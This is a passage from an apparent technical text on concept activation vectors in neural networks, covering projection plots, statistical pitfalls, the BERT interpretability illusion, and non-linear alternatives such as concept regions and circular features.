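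In some applications, users want the ranking itself rather than an explanation, and researchers can test it by asking people whether the top results show the concept. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who examine tissue samples under a microscope. A pathologist submits an image of a new patient's tissue, and SMILY returns the most similar images from past cases with their diagnoses. Sliders let the pathologist ask for more or less of a concept, such as "fused glands", a feature that helps determine the grade of a prostate cancer.

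Each slider uses a CAV. If the query has the embedding *q*, moving the slider by α changes it to q + αv, and SMILY finds the images closest to the new point. With ordinary straight-line distance,

‖u − (q + αv)‖² = ‖u − q‖² − 2α v · (u − q) + α²‖v‖².

The last term is the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on similarity to the original query and the dot product with the concept direction, with α setting their relative weight. A small α returns images that look like the query with slightly more gland fusion, while a very large α ranks images almost purely by projection score.

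Two pathologists labelled 100 images to train the CAVs. Cai and colleagues report that a CAV trained on 20 examples of a concept had a cosine of about 0.9 with the CAV trained on all the examples of that concept. This probably overstates how stable the CAVs are, because the two appear to share training examples.

The tests of the search results are more convincing. Two pathologists rated how much of a concept the results contained, without knowing which results came from a shifted query. They did this for four concepts, with ten query images each. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the shift and 2.6 without it, and the shifted results contained more of the concept in 99% of cases. A tool that instead searches for images similar to examples the user picks averaged 4.6 and did better than the unshifted search in 82% of cases.

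These ratings show that the concept increased, but not that it was the only thing that changed. A third pathologist therefore looked at the results and tried to guess each concept. This pathologist identified most of them, but for "fused glands" also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue. At the slider's highest setting, some results showed harmless connective tissue whose small dots look like heavily fused glands.

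At the negative end, users who asked for fewer fused glands expected separate glands but sometimes got no glands at all. The original CAV contrasted images of fused glands with random images without them, many of which may have had no glands. The researchers replaced it with a relative CAV, which used images of the opposite concept as the comparison set.

Twelve pathologists then used both SMILY and a conventional search tool on difficult prostate images. They rated SMILY's results as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7). They also trusted SMILY more, which is a mixed result because their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, although the study was too small to detect a subtle difference. SMILY also had two other ways of refining a search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept sliders.

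### Recommending films

*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) uses CAVs for qualities such as "funny" or "violent", on which people disagree. Its network learns an embedding for each user and each film from 20 million ratings, and predicts a rating as the dot product of the user's and the film's embeddings. The researchers trained the network without the descriptive tags that users attach to films, then used these tags to estimate directions among the film embeddings.

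One of their methods trains the direction specifically for ranking. For a film *i* that a user tagged as violent and a film *j* to which the same user gave only other tags, the cost is

log(1 + e^(−v · (uᵢ − uⱼ))),

which is small when *i* scores well above *j*. Comparing films only within one user's tags allows users to have different thresholds for calling a film violent, as long as they agree on which films are more so. On held-out tags, this method ordered 80% of such pairs correctly on average across 164 tags. It did better for "sci-fi" (91%) than for "funny" (78%).

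As a control, the researchers added an artificial tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should be unrelated to users' tastes. The same method ordered only 50.5% of those pairs correctly. This control is worth copying because it uses the real films and users to test a concept that the network should not have learned.

Agreement with independent raters was much weaker. In a separate dataset, 100 people compared popular films on attributes such as "scary" and "predictable". Göpfert and colleagues scored the films along directions trained on the tags, using cosine, which worked slightly better than the dot product. With one direction per attribute, the rank correlations were between 0.19 and 0.24. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by their total, with large differences counting double, so 0.2 means the ranking agreed with the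 raters about 60% of the time.

Allowing several directions per attribute, such as one for slapstick and one for dry satire, raised the correlation to as much as 0.39, or about 69% agreement. Part of this gain is probably circular, because the researchers assigned each rater to whichever direction best fitted that rater's own comparisons and then measured agreement on those same comparisons. Choosing the best of several directions for each person would raise the score somewhat even if the directions didn't correspond to real differences in meaning.

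Training directly on the raters' comparisons helped more. A single direction per attribute then reached 0.52, or 76% agreement, on held-out raters. All the raters judged films from the same pool of 300, so this mainly tests whether a direction generalizes to new people rather than to new films. Still, it suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from the tags rather than the embeddings.

A recommender can use such a direction when someone asks for a film that is "more funny". Göpfert and colleagues add αv to the user's embedding *p*, so the predicted rating of a film becomes

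(p + αv) · u = p · u + α v · u.

The projection score is added to the old prediction. In simulations, recommendations improved as users made more of these requests. But in the simulation based on real films, the simulated users judged funniness with the recommender's own CAV, so the request and its interpretation matched by design. The researchers acknowledge this advantage and call for tests with real users, who may mean something else by "funny".

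## Building and reading projection plots

Readers usually see projection scores in a plot rather than as raw numbers. The horizontal axis typically shows the score, and the vertical axis shows something recognizable, such as photographs, patients' ages or the network's predictions. Every plot leaves out part of the data, which limits what a reader can conclude from it.

### Strips of sorted images

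The simplest display shows the inputs with the highest and lowest scores. Kim and colleagues printed the top three and bottom three pictures from two rankings. The top pictures showed pinstripes in the "CEO" ranking and women in neckties in the "model women" ranking.

Three matching pictures are more likely to be a coincidence if the property they share is common. If 20% of the stripe pictures were pinstripes, three random pictures would all be pinstripes with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But viewers pick the property after seeing the pictures. Suppose they would notice any of 50 independent properties, each present in 20% of the collection. The chance that three random pictures share at least one of them is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for these strips because pinstripes and women are so obviously connected to the two concepts, but it would be hard to rule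 out for a vaguer concept.

The strips also don't show the rest of the ranking. If a collection of 500 stripe pictures contained 100 pinstripes, the 97 outside the strips could rank anywhere in between. An analyst who suspects that a direction follows pinstripes can label all 500 pictures and count how often a pinstripe ranks above a picture with another pattern.

Even a convincing strip doesn't show that the direction affects the output. Martin sorted zebra pictures along a direction for "banded" textures and thought the result remarkably good. But the direction had a TCAV score of 0 for zebras, meaning that a small step along it didn't raise the zebra output for any of the pictures.

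### Patients' features along an axis

With tabular data, the analyst can plot the inputs' features directly. Chen did this for the hospital dataset, which has 14 features, such as age, cancer status and blood pressure, for each of 8,873 patients. The plots show only the roughly 2,000 patients reserved for plotting. The main example uses the anchor direction of one of the five clusters. Nobody chose this direction to represent a named concept, so Chen used the plots to work out what it represents.

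A *scatter plot* has one dot per patient, with the projection score on one axis and a feature on the other. In Chen's plot for age, age tends to rise with the score. The scatter plot is the only one of Chen's displays that shows every patient, so it also shows how widely ages vary at a given score and whether the scores clump at the ends. However, it handles one continuous feature at a time.

A *heatmap* can show all 14 features at once. Chen divided the scores into seven bins of equal width between −0.99 and 0.99, and each feature into a few categories (a continuous feature can be cut into quartiles, for example). Each column of the heatmap is a bin and each row a category. The colour of a cell gives

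patients in the bin who belong to the category / all patients in the bin.

Towards the high end of this direction, metastatic cancer became more common, as did having at least one additional illness.

The division hides the number of patients in each bin. A bin with 10 cancer patients out of 20 gets the same colour as one with 250 out of 500, although the standard error is about 11 percentage points in the small bin and 2 in the large one. Bins of equal width often contain very different numbers of patients, so the analyst should print the count above each column.

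Among the other clusters, one was associated with fever, high sodium and lower ages, and another with young patients who had no cancer and often no additional illness. Chen notes that the interpretations are unsurprising, since older patients with cancer are expected to be more ill. This agreement with expectations is some evidence that the network has learned sensible associations, but a reader who already expects them may examine the plots less critically.

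### Ranking features with a chi-squared test

Chen ranked the features by how strongly they were associated with the score, using Pearson's chi-squared test. The test starts from the number of patients in each cell. If the feature and the score were independent, the expected number in a cell would be

E = (row total × column total) / all patients.

The test adds up the squared differences between the observed numbers O and the expected ones, each divided by the expected number:

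χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The p-value is the probability of getting a χ² at least this large if the feature and the score really were independent.

Suppose there are two bins with equal numbers of patients, and 50% of patients in the low bin and 60% in the high bin have diabetes. The p-value depends heavily on how many patients there are.

| Patients | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
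| 2,000 | 20.2 | 0.000007 |
| 20,000 | 202 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The association is equally strong in all three rows of the table, with a Cramér's V of about 0.1. Cramér's V is √(χ² / (n·k)), where *n* is the number of patients and *k* is one less than the number of rows or columns in the contingency table, whichever is smaller. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

In Chen's ranking, cancer came first with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²²⁵, age second with 10⁻⁴⁵, and sex ninth with 10⁻⁶. Chen reports no effect sizes, but working backwards from the p-values, with roughly 2,000 patients and seven bins, gives a V of about 0.52 for cancer and 0.14 for sex. The association is therefore substantial for cancer but weak for sex, despite the small p-value for sex.

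Thirteen of the 14 features had p-values below 0.001, which is unsurprising. The network computes each embedding from these same features, so there was little reason to expect any of them to be independent of the score. With enough patients, nearly every feature would pass the test along nearly every direction.

The p-value also doesn't show which way a feature changes. Cancer ranked first for three of the five clusters, but one of these was associated with metastatic cancer and the other two with patients who had no cancer. A high-ranking feature also may not distinguish one direction from another. Age, for example, was among the top three features for all five clusters.

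The test takes one feature at a time, so it can count the same association twice. In the second example, Chen trained a network on breast cancer patients from Rotterdam and made the plots with patients from a German study. Along one direction, age ranked first (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵⁰) and having gone through menopause ranked second (p = 10⁻⁴⁰). Since menopause depends on age, the second result adds little to the first. To find out whether menopause has an association of its own, the analyst would have to compare patients of similar age.

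Chen suggests finding combinations of features by training a decision tree to predict the score. In the hospital example, one branch of the tree predicted a score of −0.63 for patients without cancer who were under about 68 and had a serum creatinine level below 2.55. Chen warns that different splits of the data can produce different trees. A combination that appears in only one of several trees deserves little weight.

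Several other tests don't need bins. Kendall's tau checks whether a continuous feature tends to rise or fall as the score increases, and gives the direction. The Kruskal–Wallis test compares the scores of patients in different categories. These tests share the chi-squared test's other limits and, like it, can't show that a feature causes anything.

### The average prediction in each bin

A heatmap can also show what the network predicts. For each bin, Chen averaged the predicted survival curves of its patients:

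average curve for bin j at time t = (1/n_j) Σ S(t | x),

where *n_j* is the number of patients in the bin and S(t | x) is the predicted probability that patient *x* survives beyond time *t*. Along the direction associated with age and cancer, the average curve fell faster in the higher bins, so the patients most aligned with the direction had the shortest predicted survival.

The network's design almost guarantees some trend of this kind. Its last layer computes a risk score w · u + b from the embedding *u*, and the predicted curve depends on the patient only through that score. Predicted survival therefore tends to change along any direction *v* for which v · u correlates with w · u. In an embedding with at most ten dimensions, even a random direction usually has some correlation with the risk. The analyst can make the same heatmap for a few dozen random directions and check whether the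 trend along the anchor direction is unusually steep.

The curves also show predicted survival rather than how long these patients actually lived. The network's concordance index is 0.617, only modestly better than the 0.5 of random guessing, so the two could differ noticeably. A second heatmap of observed survival in the same bins would show whether it follows the same trend.

Averaging also hides variation within a bin. If half the patients in a bin have a 90% predicted chance of surviving a year and the other half have 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if every patient had a 50% predicted chance. Showing the range of predictions along with the average would distinguish the two cases.

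### Random images from each bin

Images have no ready-made list of features, so Chen printed ten random examples from each bin. The main example is the network for handwritten digits with invented survival times. As in many medical studies, some of the times were *censored*, meaning that observation ended before the event occurred. Digits with long survival times were censored more often.

| Digit | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
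|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean survival time | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.25 | 8 | 10.75 | 11 | 11.25 |
| Share censored | 1% | 3% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 38% | 71% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The table shows why 7s and 9s joined the 0s in the highest bins of the "digit 0" direction. All three digits have nearly the same mean survival time and are almost always censored, so their training targets often looked identical. Separating them would have done little to improve the network's predictions, and it predicted the order of survival times very well without doing so (concordance index 0.953). The direction therefore follows the training target more closely than it follows whether the digit is a 0.

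The two highest bins for the "digit 5" direction contained many other digits, even though no other digit has a mean survival time close to that of the 5s. Chen suspects censoring is the cause, because all the digits that scored high had censoring rates above 35%. However, these are also the digits with mean survival times of 5 or more, so longer survival could also explain the plot.

Chen also treated "censored" as a concept and computed its anchor direction. The images went from the least censored digits in the lowest bin to the most censored in the highest. As the table shows, this is also exactly the order of their survival times, so the plot can't show that the network represents censoring separately from long survival. Testing that would require new data in which some digits with short survival times were heavily censored.

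Ten random images give only a rough idea of what a bin contains. If 10% of a bin's images are 4s, the chance that a sample of ten includes none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a digit that makes up 30% of the bin, the chance falls to about 3%. Chen had the digit labels, so a heatmap showing each digit's share of every bin would have been more precise. Random images are most useful when there are no labels, or when the analyst doesn't yet know which property to label.

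### Top examples that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that people can find a convincing meaning in the top examples of almost any direction. They examined the last layer of BERT, where each sentence has an embedding of 768 numbers, and mostly looked at individual *neurons*, each of which is one of those numbers. Ranking sentences by a neuron's value is the same as projecting them onto a direction with a 1 in the neuron's position and 0 everywhere else.

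They ranked 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Neuron 221 gave a different impression in each of the three collections they describe:

- Among the Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described historical events.
- In the novels, characters took an object out of a briefcase or pocket.

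Someone who used only one collection could have labeled the neuron confidently. Cosine similarity wouldn't have prevented this, because the top sentences stayed mostly the same when the researchers scaled all the embeddings to the same length.

To measure how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern shared by at least three sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

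| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| highest-scoring for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| highest-scoring for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

The random directions, which served as a control, had no special role in the network, yet their top sentences seemed just as meaningful as those of real neurons. A clear pattern among a direction's top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the direction has a special role.

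The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the experiment has no confidence intervals. Approximate 95% intervals calculated from the counts are 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The difference between top sentences and random sentences is far too large to be chance. Neurons and random directions could still differ by ten percentage points or more.

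Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. The collections occupy different regions of the embedding space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest point along a given direction is therefore likely to differ between collections. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the sentences near that point share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. Annotators also contributed, as some found patterns in little more than half of their sets and others in nearly all.

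A few unusual sentences appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted after the researchers removed the most isolated 10%.

The same study also used the whole range of scores and found evidence that some directions do have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers split the sentences of a collection into five equal groups by score, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of combinations of neuron and word. It happened for 23–30% of them within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, where chance alone would produce less than one in a million. So a minority of the trends carried over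 to every collection, while most were specific to some of them.

### Sampling the whole range

The top of a ranking can also misrepresent a direction within a single dataset. Suppose that, out of 10,000 photographs, 100 show snow and score 3, 2,000 show dogs and score 1, and the rest score 0. The 100 highest-ranked photographs all show snow, but they contribute only 300 to the total score, while the dog photographs contribute 2,000. An analyst who looks only at the top ten would call this a snow direction and miss that dog photographs also score on it.

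Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a real neuron that behaves much like this. It is in the image network ResNet-50 and responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to animals that look like dogs. They also set each of the network's neurons to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed for every image in a standard test set. On average, the 15 images on which a neuron had its highest values accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. The top 15 mattered more than typical images, since they made up only 0.03% of the test images, but most of the effect came from images that a strip of top examples would not include.

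*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also supports this. It divided neurons' values into five bands and masked one band at a time. This changed 10–14% of the network's predictions, depending on the band. Masking only the very highest values changed 13%.

Mid-range inputs can also reveal a bias that the top examples don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the squares were on the left, the ovals in the middle and the hearts on the right. They then ranked images by the network's output for "square", which is a projection of the last embedding onto a vector of weights, plus a constant. The six highest-ranked images were all large squares,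 with no sign that position mattered. But of six random images with outputs near zero, three were other shapes on the left, where the squares usually were.

This makes sense if shape and position both add to the score. A large, clear square scores high wherever it is, but near the middle of the range, position can make up for the wrong shape. Six images are only an illustration, though, and the researchers already knew which bias to look for. Someone who didn't would need a larger sample to notice it.

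Random samples from every bin are therefore safer than the extremes. They show what typical inputs look like at each score and where the kind of content changes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses this approach explicitly to avoid the BERT illusion, drawing random images from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's highest observed value.

Equal-width bins are better for finding rare content at the extremes, equal-count bins are better for seeing what is typical, and using both takes little extra work. In the snow example, equal-width bins would separate snow from dogs but make the two look equally important, although there are 20 times as many dogs. With ten equal-count bins of 1,000 photographs each, the top bin would hold all 100 photographs of snow and 900 of dogs, so a random sample of ten from that bin would include about one of snow.

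Both kinds of bin still draw every sample from one dataset, so neither solves the problem that neuron 221 revealed. To solve it, the analyst has to repeat the whole plot on a different dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. More recent evidence suggests that even two similar datasets can give different results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied directions that an algorithm had found, without using labels, in two language models. One language model described each direction from examples, and another scored how well the description predicted where new text would fall along that direction.

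The average scores changed fairly little when the researchers used other examples, but the scores of individual directions changed a great deal. On most of their measures, the ten best-explained directions from one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best from another draw no more than expected by chance. Switching between two collections of general web text had a similar effect on the measure they tested. A direction chosen for display because its examples looked unusually clear may therefore have been chosen because of the particular examples drawn. This isn't a direct replication of the BERT result, because the descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures.

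A researcher can also write test inputs instead of relying on a collection. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that inserts many words into short template sentences and records which ones activate a feature. The agent found that one feature responded to related words about location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, a pattern missing from the available examples. It also found that another feature responded to the programming keyword "endforeach", which those examples didn't contain either.

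## Concepts that one direction cannot capture

A projection plot can be flat because the network doesn't represent the concept or because the concept doesn't lie along a single direction, and readers can't tell which from the plot alone.

Suppose one number in a patient's embedding tracks body temperature, with 0 as normal, and the concept is "abnormal temperature". Half the positive examples have a high fever and lie at +3, the other half are dangerously cold and lie at −3, and the comparison patients lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so the mean difference is zero. The usual linear classifiers fail too. Because the examples are symmetric, weights of *w* and −*w* give the same loss, and because the loss functions are convex, a weight of zero gives a loss no higher than either. Squaring the number separates the groups perfectly, since it gives 9 for every positive example and 0 for every comparison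 patient.

In a real layer, chance makes the estimated difference in means slightly nonzero, but the resulting direction is almost entirely noise, and held-out patients from both groups get similar scores along it. Plotting the patients along the temperature number would show the concept immediately, with positives at both ends and the comparison patients in the middle. The groups' spread is therefore worth comparing as well as their means.

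A direction can also pass a held-out test and still rank the wrong inputs highest. Suppose an analyst defines "striped" with photographs of zebras and pinstripe suits, and a layer has one coordinate for horse-like animals and one for formal clothes. Zebras lie at (4, 0), suits at (0, 4) and the comparison photographs at (0, 0). The mean difference is (2, 2). Every zebra and every suit scores 8 along this direction, and the comparison photographs score 0. But a horse rider in a plain dark jacket, at (3, 3), scores 12. Cosine similarity also ranks the rider first, at 1 compared with 0.71 for the zebras and suits.

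Clustering the positive examples first and computing one direction per cluster would help. If we take the higher of each photograph's two scores, zebras and suits score 16 and the rider scores 12. The rider still scores far above the comparison photographs because none of the numbers in this layer measures stripes.

### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) starts from a similar problem in an animal classifier. The classifier has to separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows linearly in its last layer, because its output is a linear function of that layer, but nothing in training requires it to separate striped animals from unstriped ones. In the paper's illustration, the striped animals occupy two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the unstriped ones. This depends on having only two dimensions, since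 in three or more a flat surface can usually divide four tight clusters into any two groups. The problem is more likely when a layer has few dimensions and the concept spans many clusters.

Their method replaces the direction with a region:

1. Collect equal numbers of positive and comparison inputs (200 of each in their main experiments) and compute their embeddings.
2. Choose a *kernel*, a function κ(u, u′) that is large when two embeddings are close. A common choice is exp(−‖u − u′‖²/2s²), where *s* sets how close counts as close.
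3. Score an embedding by its *concept density*, which is its average κ with the positives minus its average κ with the comparison inputs.
4. For a yes-or-no answer, train a support vector machine with the same kernel. The embeddings it accepts form the *concept activation region*.

The density replaces the projection score. For the temperature example with *s* = 1, it gives:

| Patient at | Projection | Square | Concept density |
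|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.49 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.00 |

The density is high for both groups of positives but zero for the most extreme patient, as it would be for any input unlike all the examples. A high density means that an input resembles the positive examples, not that it expresses the concept strongly, so density is a poor replacement when the ranking is supposed to show how strongly each input expresses the concept.

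Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that fall in the region. Its correlation with the share that people had labelled as showing the concept was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. This test suits TCAR better because TCAR estimates that share directly, while TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step. Stronger evidence for using regions is that they classified held-out examples more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers.

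Concept detectors don't always need curved boundaries, though. In the paper's medical example, a network predicted deaths from prostate cancer, and the detectors recognized five grades of cancer with 90–100% accuracy. Those detectors used a linear kernel, so an ordinary classifier direction would have been enough.

### A direction for each input

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, still use a direction but let it vary from one input to the next. They copy the network and retrain its later layers to predict the concept, extending the retraining to earlier layers until accuracy on held-out concept labels stops improving. This gives a non-linear concept model c(u), which replaces the projection score for ranking inputs.

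To measure the concept's effect on a class output g(u), they use gradients. The gradient ∇c lists how fast *c* changes with each number in the embedding. The shortest step that raises *c* by a small amount ε is ε∇c/‖∇c‖². This step changes the output by ε times

∇c · ∇g / ‖∇c‖²,

which is the *concept gradient*. If *c* is linear, ∇c is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to the ordinary sensitivity along a CAV, apart from a scaling factor.

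In the temperature example, suppose both the concept and the predicted risk equal u². Both gradients are 2u, so the concept gradient is 1 at both +3 and −3, which correctly shows that risk rises one for one with abnormality. A small step in a fixed direction towards higher temperatures raises the predicted risk for feverish patients and lowers it for cold ones. With equal numbers of each, the TCAV score is a neutral 0.5.

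Bai and colleagues tested the concept gradient on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as eye colour. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by estimated importance and checked how many of those labelled as present were among the top 30. In Inception v3, the concept gradient recovered 98% and TCAV 73%. But an attribute can be present without affecting the output, so this doesn't directly test importance. They also ran a synthetic test in which the true effects were known. The concept gradient's mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV.

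### A cloud of directions

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) represent a concept as a distribution of directions, called a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had a language model write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that did not. They drew 1,000 of each, trained a linear classifier on another model's embeddings of them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 1,000 weight vectors, treating each coordinate as independent, and sampled new directions from it.

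Each embedding gets a range of scores instead of a single projection score. If the directions have mean μ and variance σᵢ² in coordinate *i*, the scores of an embedding *u* have mean μ · u and variance σ₁²u₁² + σ₂²u₂² + …. An analyst could draw this range as an error bar on a projection plot.

Zhao and colleagues mainly used the directions to change a model's output. They asked Llama-2-7B for angry film reviews while adding a "joyful" direction to its embeddings, and had another model rate the reviews. At each method's best strength, average joyfulness was 2.98 with their method, 3.02 with a single classifier trained on all the data, and 1.80 with the mean difference. At those strengths, their method's text was also less repetitive and chaotic than the single classifier's (4.86 against 5.92, where lower is better).

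The gain is therefore in fluency rather than joyfulness, and they averaged the sampled vectors back into one direction for this test. The cloud is also of little use for finding out whether a concept has several parts. All 1,000 classifiers learned from overlapping samples of the same descriptions, so their spread mostly reflects sampling noise. In the temperature example, every classifier would give a noisy estimate of zero, and averaging them would not help.

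### Days on a circle

Some concepts need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, but the days of the week, which several language models represent in order around a circle, are irreducible.

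If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, projecting them onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The score shows how far a day is from Monday but not whether it comes before or after. Comparing all the days with unrelated words does not help either, because the days average to the centre of the circle.

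Engels and colleagues replace the score with an angle. They project the embeddings onto the five directions in which they vary most, then fit a linear map that sends day *k* to the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The angle of a new input's point gives its position in the week. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifts towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

To test whether the circle affects a model's answers, the researchers asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the embedding to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire embedding did. But GPT-2, which also has the circles, answered only 8 of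 49 and 10 of 144 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

A model can represent the months on a circle and still calculate with them in another way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle of months. When the researchers transplanted the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The sums also lie on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so a single direction wouldn't capture them either.

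The circles partly fit the linear representation hypothesis, because each lies in a plane that a linear map can recover. The representation is linear but needs two dimensions instead of one. In the temperature example, however, no linear map of any number of dimensions separates the groups.

### How far linearity holds

Lee and colleagues list many concepts that researchers have found along directions, including film-review sentiment and the latitude of places. Exceptions include numbers and the periodic table, which form spirals, and word position in a recurrent network, which forms concentric layers. Whether a relation is linear may depend on how often the two things appear together in the training text. In two language models, researchers found linear relations between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, but not between companies and their chief executives.

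A direction that fails to capture a concept in one layer may work in another. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in a model's middle layers, although the theoretical arguments for linearity mostly concern the last layer. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch unexplained.

The strong form of the hypothesis fails, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that directions can approximate some concepts over a useful range. That seems right, so a linear method is a sensible first attempt. A flat plot is a reason to try another method before concluding that the concept is absent.

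### What a flexible detector shows

Replacing a single direction with a more flexible detector has a drawback, because a flexible enough detector can find nearly any concept. For example, with a narrow enough kernel, the detector can draw a separate region around each positive example, whatever the labels are. Testing on held-out inputs detects this kind of memorization, but not every kind.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained detectors to label each word's part of speech from a language model's embeddings. As a control, they also trained detectors on random labels, giving each word in the vocabulary one label that stayed the same in every sentence. A detector can learn these labels only by recognizing individual words, but it can then apply them to those words in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the accuracy on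 part-of-speech labels minus the accuracy on random labels.

| Detector | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear detector gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the embeddings are organized by parts of speech.

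Interventions can also mislead when they rely on non-linear functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for functions that rearrange an embedding so that one part of it acts as a variable in a simple algorithm. They tested each function by swapping that part between inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted function can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. In their experiments, non-linear functions reached 100% accuracy on this test even with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear functions came close to that only in a fully trained model.

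*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the restriction to simple detectors, arguing that researchers should use the best detector available to measure how much information an embedding contains. But it also shows that, by this standard, a model's embeddings contain as much information about grammar as the original sentence, so a detector's success provides no information about the network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts this and proposes judging detectors by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

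That is the more useful standard for explanations. In the temperature example, adding one squared term raises accuracy from chance to 100%, and a single term can memorize very little. Requiring detectors to be linear would also be too strict, because the network's later layers are non-linear and could use the squared value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows a gap between what linear and non-linear methods can read from a layer, even when the layer stores every feature as a direction.

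A detector with high selectivity can still be detecting something that accompanies the property, although Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the embedding encodes the property itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the embeddings came from a model with random weights. Accuracy on this control therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the detector, so comparing selectivity across networks or layers can mislead.

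The same kind of control would suit the bird experiment. Bai and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels, so a concept model could predict an attribute such as eye colour by recognizing the species, without detecting the colour itself. An analyst could measure how much this contributes by assigning random attributes to each species, retraining the concept model, and testing it on new photographs of the same species. Testing the real attributes on species left out of training would show whether the model had learned the attributes themselves.

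## Whether the network uses a concept it encodes

A layer can hold information that no later layer reads. Barez and colleagues describe some of it as "leftover" from earlier processing. Evidence for the encoding claim therefore doesn't settle the use claim, and it also leaves open how the information got there. It helps to keep three findings apart:

- **Decodable:** an analyst can read the concept from the embedding.
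- **Learned:** training put it there, or at least made it easier to read.
- **Used:** the output changes when the concept's representation changes.

A concept can be decodable without being learned, because some information passes through a network whatever its weights are. The network may even use a concept that training didn't create. For example, if the random starting weights already separate stripes from plain surfaces, training may only need to connect that signal to the output for "zebra".

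### Did training put the concept there?

To find out, the analyst repeats the analysis twice with the same examples, labels and held-out inputs. The first repeat replaces the embeddings with the raw inputs or simple summaries of those inputs. The second takes the embeddings from a copy of the network with random weights, as in the BERT example.

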